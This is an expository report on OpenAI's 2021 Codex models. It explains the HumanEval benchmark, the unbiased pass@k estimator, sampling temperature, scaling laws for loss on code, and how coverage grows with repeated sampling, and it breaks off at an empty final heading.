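# The Codex findings on code loss and repeated sampling

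## Codex, the HumanEval test and the pass@k measure

Codex is a family of language models that OpenAI trained to write Python code and presented in July 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported two regularities in these models. First, test loss, a model's average prediction error on code outside its training set, falls as a power law as the model gets larger. Second, a model solves far more problems when it can try each one many times than when it gets only one try. They quantified the second result with the HumanEval benchmark and pass@k, a measure that has remained in use longer than either the models or the benchmark.

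A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in code, a symbol or a run of spaces. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches a stopping point. One complete attempt at a problem is called a sample. Because the draws are random, a second sample from the same prompt will often be a different program, and it is sometimes correct when the first was wrong.

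### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT, its line of general text models, which means it continued their training on narrower data. The largest Codex model has 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the smallest that Chen and colleagues tested has 12 million. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of distinct Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines, or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB. Training ran for 100 billion tokens.

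Starting from a model already trained on English made training converge faster but, to the Codex team's surprise, did not improve the final result, perhaps because the code dataset was so large. GPT-3's tokenizer suits prose but uses many tokens on the indentation of code, so the team added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens by about 30%.

A second family of models, Codex-S, was trained further on standalone functions that pass their tests. About 10,000 of the training problems came from programming contest and interview sites, and about 40,000 came from the test runs of open-source projects. The team dropped any problem that the 12-billion-parameter Codex failed in all 100 samples, judging it either ambiguous or too hard.

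In this report, "Codex" means the 2021 models. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a separate system with the same name, a coding agent that edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment. That agent is built on a version of the later o3 model.

### HumanEval and functional correctness

HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems. Each has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring that describes in English what the function should do, a reference solution, and unit tests (7.7 on average). A unit test runs the function on a particular input and checks the output. The model receives the signature and docstring and has to write the function's body.

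Three of the problems show the range of difficulty. One is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passes the tests with probability 0.9. Another is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, for which the probability is 0.17. A third supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating the characters within each group of three, and the task is to write the function that undoes it. The probability for this problem is 0.005, or one sample in 200.

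An answer counts as correct if it passes all the unit tests. Previously, researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference answer, using either exact match or BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. But the same program can be written in many ways. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model writing "if (b)" where the reference has "if (b == true)". The two behave identically when b is a true-or-false value, but a text comparison still marks a difference.

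Chen and colleagues checked whether BLEU could serve as a rough guide to correctness. They computed it for the 12-billion-parameter model's HumanEval samples and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so a higher BLEU score is weak evidence that a program works. They also favor tests because programmers judge code by running them. A wrong program can still pass the tests, so "correct" in HumanEval results means only that a program passed them.

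The team wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains many solutions to published exercises. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. The training files also dated from more than a year before HumanEval's release. Recall of published answers is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 2021 results, although the team did not claim that every problem was new in substance.

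That protection is gone for newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four public base models answer one benchmark problem and then keep generating. A problem counts as leaked only if the model reproduces its full text and the reference solution, neither of which was in the prompt. By that standard, 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked into Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 73.8% into MiMo-V2.5-Base, and 6.7% into Hy3-preview-Base, the lowest of the four. These figures probably underestimate exposure, since a model can train on a problem without reciting it word for word. HumanEval is also too easy now. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), frontier models score 95% or more, and most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the dataset.

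### What pass@k measures

Kulal and colleagues introduced the measure as "success rate at B", the share of test cases in which a system produces an accepted program within B trials. Their system translated pseudocode into C++ and tried candidate programs in order, starting with the most probable. Chen and colleagues, who credit them with pass@k, applied the idea to k independent random samples from a language model. A problem counts as solved if any of the k samples passes the tests.

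Suppose one sample solves a given problem with probability p. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over the benchmark's problems. For the three problems above, pass@1 is the average of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which is 0.36. At k = 10 the three chances rise to nearly 1, 0.84 and 0.05, so pass@10 is 0.63.

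The formula applies to each problem separately, so the averaging has to come last. Putting the average pass@1 of 0.36 into the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.99, because this assumes that all three problems are equally hard.

### Estimating it without bias

Nobody knows p, the probability that a single sample passes, for a real problem, so pass@k has to be estimated from a finite number of samples. The obvious method is to draw k samples per problem, check whether any passes, and report the share of problems solved. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1.

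Chen and colleagues draw more samples than they need. For each problem they generate n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. They then average over problems. In the paper n is 200 and k goes up to 100. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one, so the whole expression is the share of groups with at least one.

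If n = 5, c = 1 and k = 2, the five samples form ten pairs. Four pairs include the one correct sample and six contain only failures, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

"Unbiased" means that if one repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the fact that c follows a binomial distribution: the chance of exactly i correct samples is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i). The expected value of the fraction is therefore the sum, over i from 0 to n − k, of

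[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i).

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k trials, which add up to 1. The sum therefore equals (1 − p)^k, the chance that k samples all fail.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a shorter argument that the estimator is unbiased. Any group of k samples out of the n is a set of k independent samples, so checking that group for a success gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate of pass@k. The estimator averages this check over all the groups, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased. They also show that the estimator's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, because the expected value of any estimate from n samples is a polynomial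 in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k.

Estimating p by c/n and putting it into the formula gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is too low on average. The table lists every outcome for a problem with p = 0.2, five samples and k = 2, where the true pass@2 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

| Correct samples (c) | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3277 | 0 | 0 |
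| 1 | 0.4096 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.2048 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.0512 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.360 | 0.328 |

In the row for c = 1, the shortcut is exactly right and the unbiased estimate is too high. Over all the rows, the shortcut is still too low on average because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, which rises steeply and then flattens. An overestimate of p therefore adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. Chen and colleagues mention another explanation, that the shortcut amounts to drawing k samples from the pool of n with replacement, so it can pick the same failure twice.

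The error also occurs in larger experiments. For the string-unscrambling problem, with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 0.39, but the shortcut with 200 samples averages about 0.33. Because the bias shrinks as n grows, a team that drew more samples per problem would appear to have a better model.

Unbiased estimates can still be poor for a single hard problem. With p = 0.005 and 200 samples, there is a 37% chance of seeing no correct sample, which makes the estimate of pass@100 equal to 0; a single correct sample makes it 0.5. These errors even out only when averaged over many problems. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, treat this noise as the main obstacle when success rates are small, and pool information across problems to reduce it. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, also fit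 a distribution of success rates to the whole benchmark, which lets them extrapolate to values of k beyond the number of samples. They advise keeping the counting estimator whenever n is at least k. They also study a stricter measure with a similar name, Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For Pass^k, the shortcut overestimates instead of underestimating.

One practical difficulty remains. C(200, 100) is a number with 59 digits, and dividing one such number by another invites rounding errors. The code that Chen and colleagues published, which the blog post *What is pass@k evaluation metric?* (2025) reproduces, avoids the large numbers by rewriting the fraction as a product of c factors:

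C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) · (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) · … · (1 − k/n).

If fewer than k samples failed, every group of k must contain a success, so the code returns 1 directly. In the example with n = 5, c = 1 and k = 2, the product has a single factor, 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, so the estimate is again 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

### Temperature

Pass@k depends on both the model and the sampling settings, mainly the temperature. At each step, the model produces a score for every possible next token, and the sampling program divides the scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities. The lower the temperature, the larger the differences between the divided scores. Suppose that at temperature 1 one token has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. The alternative's probability falls to about 0.15 at temperature 0.8 and about 0.001 at 0.2. At temperature 0, the program always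 picks the more likely token.

Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature rises with k. For their model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures give more varied samples, and only one sample has to succeed under pass@k.

That explanation is incomplete. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that for any single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p. The best temperature for one sample is therefore also the best for a hundred samples for that problem. If the best temperature for a whole benchmark changes with k, the cause must be the mix of problems.

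Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Half the problems are easy, with a success rate that falls from 0.60 at temperature 0 to 0.30 at temperature 1. The other half are hard, with a success rate that rises from 0.25 to 0.40 over the same range. With one sample, the losses on the easy half outweigh the gains on the hard half, so the best temperature is 0. With ten samples, the easy problems are almost always solved at any temperature, the remaining failures are mostly on hard problems, and the best temperature is 0.67. Moving from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 from 42.5% to 37.5% and raises pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0%.

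Jeong gives a second mix in which the best temperature falls as k grows, so the rise in the Codex results depends on those models and problems and does not follow from the definition of pass@k. Jeong also corrects Slocum and colleagues, who had suggested that high temperatures help because they spread out the success rates of different problems, and had cited Jensen's inequality in support. Pass@k is a concave function of the success rate, so more spread around the same average lowers it. To raise pass@k, high temperatures must help the hard problems in particular.

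Measurements on newer models fit this account. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on coding, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, and the average best temperature changed with the difficulty of the question. The researchers then computed the best way to divide k samples among several temperatures. This division beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but choosing one temperature to suit k recovered much of that gain.

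The Codex team tuned the temperature separately for each k. This is reasonable, but it makes the scores less uniform than they look, because a model's best pass@1 and best pass@100 generally come from different batches of samples. For Codex-S, the team used temperatures that were even further apart, 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100.

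## Test loss on code and its link to pass rates

Test loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

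A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

### The Codex fit

Chen and colleagues measured loss on a portion of their GitHub Python files that they had held out from training. Across their models it followed

loss = (N / 5.92×10^7)^(−0.13),

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers). The constant, 59.2 million, is the size at which the fitted loss equals 1. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.13), or 0.914, a cut of about 9%. A tenfold increase cuts it by about 26%. To halve the loss, one needs 2^(1/0.13) times as many parameters, which is about 207 times.

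*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found the same kind of curve for general text, with an exponent of 0.076. Doubling the parameters then cuts the loss by 5%, a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%, and halving the loss takes about 9,100 times as many parameters. Loss on code therefore fell faster with size than loss on text had, but differences in training could explain some of the gap between the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages until they had nearly stopped improving. The Codex models had already trained on text, and each then trained on 100 billion tokens of code.

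The constant is less meaningful than the exponent because, as Kaplan and colleagues warn, it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Codex's whitespace tokens let it represent code with 30% fewer tokens. If the total loss on a file stayed the same, GPT-3's tokenizer would have spread it over more tokens, making the loss per token 30% lower. The exponent would still be 0.13, but the constant would drop from 59.2 million to about 4 million.

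Only model size varied, so the fit doesn't show how more training data would affect loss. It also has no irreducible loss, a constant that remains however large the model gets. Taken literally, the formula implies that loss would fall toward zero as models grow, and that a large enough model could predict every variable name and comment a programmer might choose. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their own data but wrote that loss must eventually level off. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models, because the slope can change between experimental regimes.

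### Adding data and a floor

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, varied both size and data. They trained 117 models from scratch on public code in many languages, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and measured loss on a private codebase written for production use. They fitted

loss = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983,

where D is the number of training tokens. The 0.2193 is the irreducible loss. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and from having too little data.

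The exponent of 0.4853 isn't directly comparable to the Codex exponent of 0.13, because it describes only the middle term, while the Codex exponent describes the whole loss. With D fixed at 100 billion, raising N from 0.2 to 3.8 billion shrinks the middle term from 0.050 to 0.012. The other two terms together stay at 0.259, so the total falls from 0.309 to 0.271. A plain power law through those two totals has an exponent of about 0.045, well below the Codex figure. This comparison is still rough, since the tokenizers, programming languages and test code differ.

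The floor of 0.2193 is also less certain than its four decimal places suggest, because it depends on which formula is fitted. Luo and colleagues fitted a second formula, called Farseer, in which the benefit of data depends on model size. It matched their runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%, but its floor is practically zero. They argue that a floor near zero is plausible because almost every stretch of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite training set, which leaves just one possible next token. But that argument is about memorizing the training set, while test loss is measured on new code, where the same beginning can continue in several ways.

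Luo and colleagues then trained three models, each with the same large amount of compute but a different ratio of tokens to parameters. The usual recommendation for text is twenty tokens per parameter.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

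The middle ratio performed best, as both formulas had predicted, but its lead over the text recommendation is only 1.2%, from a single run at each ratio. Both formulas had also ranked 424 ahead of 20, but 20 did better in the runs. The evidence that code needs more data per parameter than text is therefore reasonable, but it does not determine the best ratio precisely.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the earlier study behind the figure of 20, found a different trend on GitHub code. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.53 and the best token count as compute to the power 0.47, close to the even split for text. Under those exponents, ten times the compute lowers the best number of tokens per parameter by about 13%, whereas under the exponents in the formula from Luo and colleagues it rises by about 73%. The studies used different code and different fitting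 methods, and either could explain the discrepancy.

### Python, and whether data or size matters more

Codex was trained only on Python, which is an unusual case among programming languages. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (a separate paper with the same main title), Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, 60 for each of seven languages. The models had 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 64 billion tokens. Python had the largest exponents for both size and data, so its reducible loss fell fastest as either increased. It also had the highest irreducible loss. C# had the lowest, followed by Java and Rust, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

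Yang and colleagues explain the order by strictness. C# requires declared types and has consistent conventions, while Python lets programmers write the same thing in many ways. This is plausible, but loss per token also depends on how much routine text a language requires. Predictable boilerplate lowers a language's average loss even if its programs are just as hard to write. Whatever the explanation, the result makes the missing floor in the Codex fit more serious, because the Codex team fitted Python's loss with a curve that falls to zero, and Python has the highest floor of the seven languages.

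The two 2025 studies seem to conflict on whether to add data or parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that, in every language, more data helps more than a larger model. Luo and colleagues stress that code models gain strongly from size, more than text models do, and that it takes a great many tokens to get a given improvement from data.

Putting numbers into the formula from Luo and colleagues resolves part of the conflict. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the size term is 0.023 and the data term is 0.064. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.007, and doubling the data lowers it by 0.012, so at that point more data helps more, as Yang and colleagues would expect. When Luo and colleagues emphasize size, they are comparing code with text, which is a different question from how to improve a given code model.

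The fits disagree about how to divide larger budgets between tokens and parameters. In the Luo fit, the exponent for data (0.30) is smaller than the one for size (0.49), so the data term shrinks more slowly and larger budgets should go increasingly to tokens. Yang and colleagues also fitted a law for their best mixture of languages, using loss on code generation and translation together. Its exponents are 0.69 for data and 0.22 for size, so larger budgets would go increasingly to parameters. Because the two fits use loss on different tasks, they do not settle the question, and neither is a safe guide far beyond the few billion parameters on which it is mainly based.

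### Why starting from English text did not help

Measurements that Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), a few months before the Codex paper, help explain why starting from GPT-3's weights did not improve the final models. They trained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python, and measured how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, training on English first lowered the loss as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of Python would have.

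That benefit does not keep pace as real Python becomes plentiful. Where code was scarce, the equivalent amount of Python followed

1.9×10^4 · F^0.18 · N^0.38,

with F the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. Because the exponent on F is far below 1, a tenfold increase in Python raises the value of the English training by only about half. Putting in 12 billion parameters and 159 billion characters, roughly the size of the Codex dataset, gives about 13 billion characters, or 8% more data. This stretches the formula well outside the conditions in which it fitted, but a bonus of that size would be hard to see in the loss.

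When Python data was abundant, the smallest pre-trained models in this study finished worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that the earlier training acts as a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering. They did little tuning for this case and left open whether large models behave the same way. The Codex team reported no such harm.

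Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed English and code in a single training run. They repeated all 117 runs with 30% natural language and again with 70%, and compared models that had seen equal amounts of code. According to their fitted curves, some English helps small models that have little code, while at 0.94 billion parameters pure code is better at every ratio of data to model size. The benefit is clearest at 31.6 million parameters, but they trained no model that small, so this part is an extrapolation. Mixing is also a different procedure from training on English first. In all three studies, English does little to reduce loss on code once a model has enough code to learn from.

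### From loss to solved problems

A modest fall in loss can mean a large change in what a model writes. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, the typical probability of reproducing a particular ten-token line is e^(−10 × loss). The Codex formula gives a loss of 1.23 for a model with 12 million parameters, which makes that probability about 1 in 220,000. For 12 billion parameters, the loss is 0.50 and the probability is about 1 in 150. Pass rates cannot be calculated from these probabilities and have to be measured separately, because a problem has many correct solutions and the test loss also covers comments, configuration files and everything else on GitHub.

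The table shows the HumanEval results of Chen and colleagues alongside the loss their formula gives when N is the size in each model's name.

| Codex model | Loss from the formula | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12M | 1.23 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 25M | 1.12 | 3.2% | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| 42M | 1.05 | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| 85M | 0.95 | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300M | 0.81 | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
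| 679M | 0.73 | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| 2.5B | 0.61 | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12B | 0.50 | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

As model size increased a thousandfold, loss fell by 59%, while pass@1 rose about fourteenfold and pass@100 about eightfold. Chen and colleagues describe both pass rates as roughly a sigmoid in the logarithm of the parameter count, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The pass@1 data cover only the lower part of the curve, so the leveling off is an assumption for pass@1.

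The relation holds within one family of models. GPT-J, an openly available 6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code, scored 11.6% at pass@1, below the 300-million-parameter Codex model. GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters scored close to zero. Codex-S, which was further trained on standalone functions, beat Codex models of the same size by an average of 6.5 percentage points at pass@1 and 15.1 at pass@100. Its advantage came from training material that resembled the test, a resemblance that neither parameter count nor average loss on GitHub files is designed to measure.

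### Forecasting pass rates

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's pass rates and its loss on code before the model was finished. The loss forecast was for the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law in training compute plus an irreducible loss, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate.

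The other forecast was for HumanEval, based on models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Here the quantity was the mean log pass rate: take the logarithm of each problem's pass rate, then average. The team found that

−(mean log pass rate) ≈ a·C^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems much more weight than pass@1 does. For the three HumanEval problems described earlier, with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, the ordinary average is 0.36. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of only 0.09. Improving the hardest problem from 0.005 to 0.01 raises the mean log as much as improving the middle one from 0.17 to 0.34.

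This choice excluded any problem that at least one model in the fit failed to solve in a large number of samples, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before training ended, which made the forecast a real test. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and those for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also found that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale. The forecast covered averages over problems that small models could already sometimes solve, so it offers no evidence about problems that only a larger model can solve.

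Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked how such forecasts change when a model gets k attempts. They used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with many saved checkpoints, and tested it on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. For each k they fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α,

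allowing all three constants to change with k. As k went from 1 to 10,000, the exponent α rose from 0.121 to 0.375. Tenfold more compute therefore removes about 24% of the reducible part at k = 1 and about 58% at k = 10,000. The floor E fell from about 2 to practically zero by k = 100.

A floor of 2 at k = 1 would mean that no amount of compute could raise pass@1 above e^(−2), or 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although its training data included part of the benchmark's training set, so the floor cannot be a property of the problems. It probably reflects the Pythia models and the range over which the team fitted the curve. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the floor was still about 0.45 at k = 10,000 and the exponent reached 0.58.

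Schaeffer and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it only to checkpoints that used less compute and forecasting the one that used the most. On GSM8K, this worked when the best checkpoint in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for k = 10,000. They also tried replacing compute with the probability a model gives to the benchmark's worked solutions, which is closely related to loss. The final forecasts were about as accurate, but the fitted constants settled much earlier, with models that used up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. They have no explanation for why the probability of one particular solution tracks success so well when many others are possible. On MATH, the constants in this relation were less stable.

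Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that forecasting benchmark scores directly from compute was more accurate than first forecasting loss on the correct answers and then converting that loss to a score. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, which used models of up to 17 billion parameters, the direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step forecasts. Loss and score were closely correlated, but errors in the loss forecast carried over into the score forecast. For HumanEval pass@1, the direct forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used in the fit.

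Krajewski and colleagues also fitted HumanEval pass@k to compute and k together, and found that extra samples reduce −log(pass@k) by a larger factor in models with more training compute. This agrees with the rising exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues found, in different models and on a coding benchmark. However, a second set of models that the Apple team trained on web text alone did no better than chance on code, so compute predicts pass rates only for a given mixture of training data.

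## How the share of solved problems grows with more samples

Codex-12B, the largest Codex model, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with 100. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues instead give 70.2% for 100 samples.

The share of solved problems rises steeply with more samples, but it would rise far more steeply if all the problems were equally hard. At a success rate of 28.8% on every problem, ten samples would solve 96.7% of them and 100 samples practically all. The three example problems from HumanEval show why the actual rise is slower. Their average solve rate is 63% at k = 10 and still only 80% at k = 100. With 100 samples, the model almost always solves the two easier problems, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the string-unscrambling problem, which it still misses 61% of the time.

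If a model solves a problem once in k tries on average, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in k samples. With a success rate ten times higher, the chance is nearly 100%, and with one ten times lower, it is under 10%. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples therefore helps mainly with problems that the model solves between once in 100 and once in 1,000 tries. The gain depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

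The Codex team also tried up to 1,000 samples per problem on APPS, a set of 5,000 test problems at three difficulty levels. Each prompt included one example input and its output.

| APPS problems | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 9.65% | 20.20% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 0.51% | 2.04% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 0.09% | 1.05% | 3.23% |

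Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised the introductory score by about a quarter and tripled the competition score. Some of the remaining programs failed only because they exceeded the three-second limit on some tests. If these are also accepted, the competition score at k = 1,000 is 5.85%.

### Up to 10,000 samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling on five benchmarks, using the term "coverage" for pass@k. They took 128 problems from each of two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. CodeContests comes from programming competitions, and SWE-bench Lite tests whether a model can resolve issues that users reported in real software projects.

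*Large Language Monkeys* generated up to 10,000 samples per problem, but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a whole session of reading and editing code through a software tool.

| Model | Benchmark | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% (k = 10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% (k = 10,000) |
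| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (k = 1) | 56% (k = 250) |

With 250 attempts per problem, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best single-attempt system at the time, which scored 43%. This comparison assumes that the project's own tests can identify a working attempt.

The Pythia-160M result needs more caution because MATH answers are graded only on the final result, and in 10,000 tries a model will sometimes get the right answer by luck when it is a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correctly answered GSM8K solutions and found valid reasoning in 96. This is weak evidence that Pythia-160M reasoned validly on MATH, since it has a fiftieth of the parameters and the questions are harder.

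Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, k, but were shifted sideways. Raising coverage from one level to another therefore took roughly the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one.

### The coverage law

Many of the curves approximately follow

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with a and b positive. Brown and colleagues borrowed this form from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates, replacing training compute with the number of samples. They also take the logarithm after averaging over problems, so a problem with no successes does not break the formula.

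Two of the SWE-bench figures are enough to illustrate the law, but not to test it. At k = 1, −log(0.159) is 1.84, so a is 1.84. At k = 250, −log(0.56) is 0.58, so b is about 0.21. Extending that curve gives about 65% at k = 1,000, and reaching 90% would take nearly 900,000 attempts per issue. At k = 5, the curve gives 27% but the measured figure was 29.6%, so the curve is a few points off even between the two points used to fit it.

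The Codex-12B figures do not fit a single curve of this kind, because the exponent is 0.21 between one and ten samples and 0.37 between ten and 100. The change in temperature may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still a reason not to extrapolate from a curve fitted to two points.

Brown and colleagues describe the law as less exact than the scaling laws for training. It fits worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departs from it. More samples also don't help until a model has a realistic chance of success. On CodeContests, none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any problem with 10,000 samples per problem. The researchers suspect that Pythia had trained on too little code.

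### Why the average follows a power law

The power law seems odd at first because no single problem follows it. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. When that chance is small, −log(pass@k) nearly equals it, so −log(pass@k) should fall exponentially too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this holds for individual problems in the Pythia results on MATH, although the average over the same problems still followed a power law.

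Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failure is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model still fails on 10% of problems after nine samples and on 1% after 99. If every problem instead had a success rate of 0.5, the same average, nine samples would leave only 0.2% unsolved. The even spread leaves more unsolved because it includes some problems with very low success rates, which make up a growing share of the remaining failures as the number of samples increases.

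Other distributions give other exponents. Suppose the density of success rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average failure at large k is approximately

∫₀^∞ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. The even spread is the case b = 1. If b is below 1, very hard problems are more crowded near zero and coverage grows more slowly. If b is above 1, they are scarcer and it grows faster.

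Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b at large k implies a density of this shape near zero. This also explains an exception in experiments on jailbreaking, in which attackers repeatedly try to get a model to answer harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, −log of the average success rate fell faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every request within their budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the fall.

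The theorem applies at large k, but the exponent of 0.21 in the SWE-bench illustration comes from coverage between 16% and 56%, so it does not show the density of very hard issues. The theorem also does not explain why success rates would have such a distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat power laws. If they are right, the exponent depends partly on which problems the benchmark includes.

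### Limits on extrapolation

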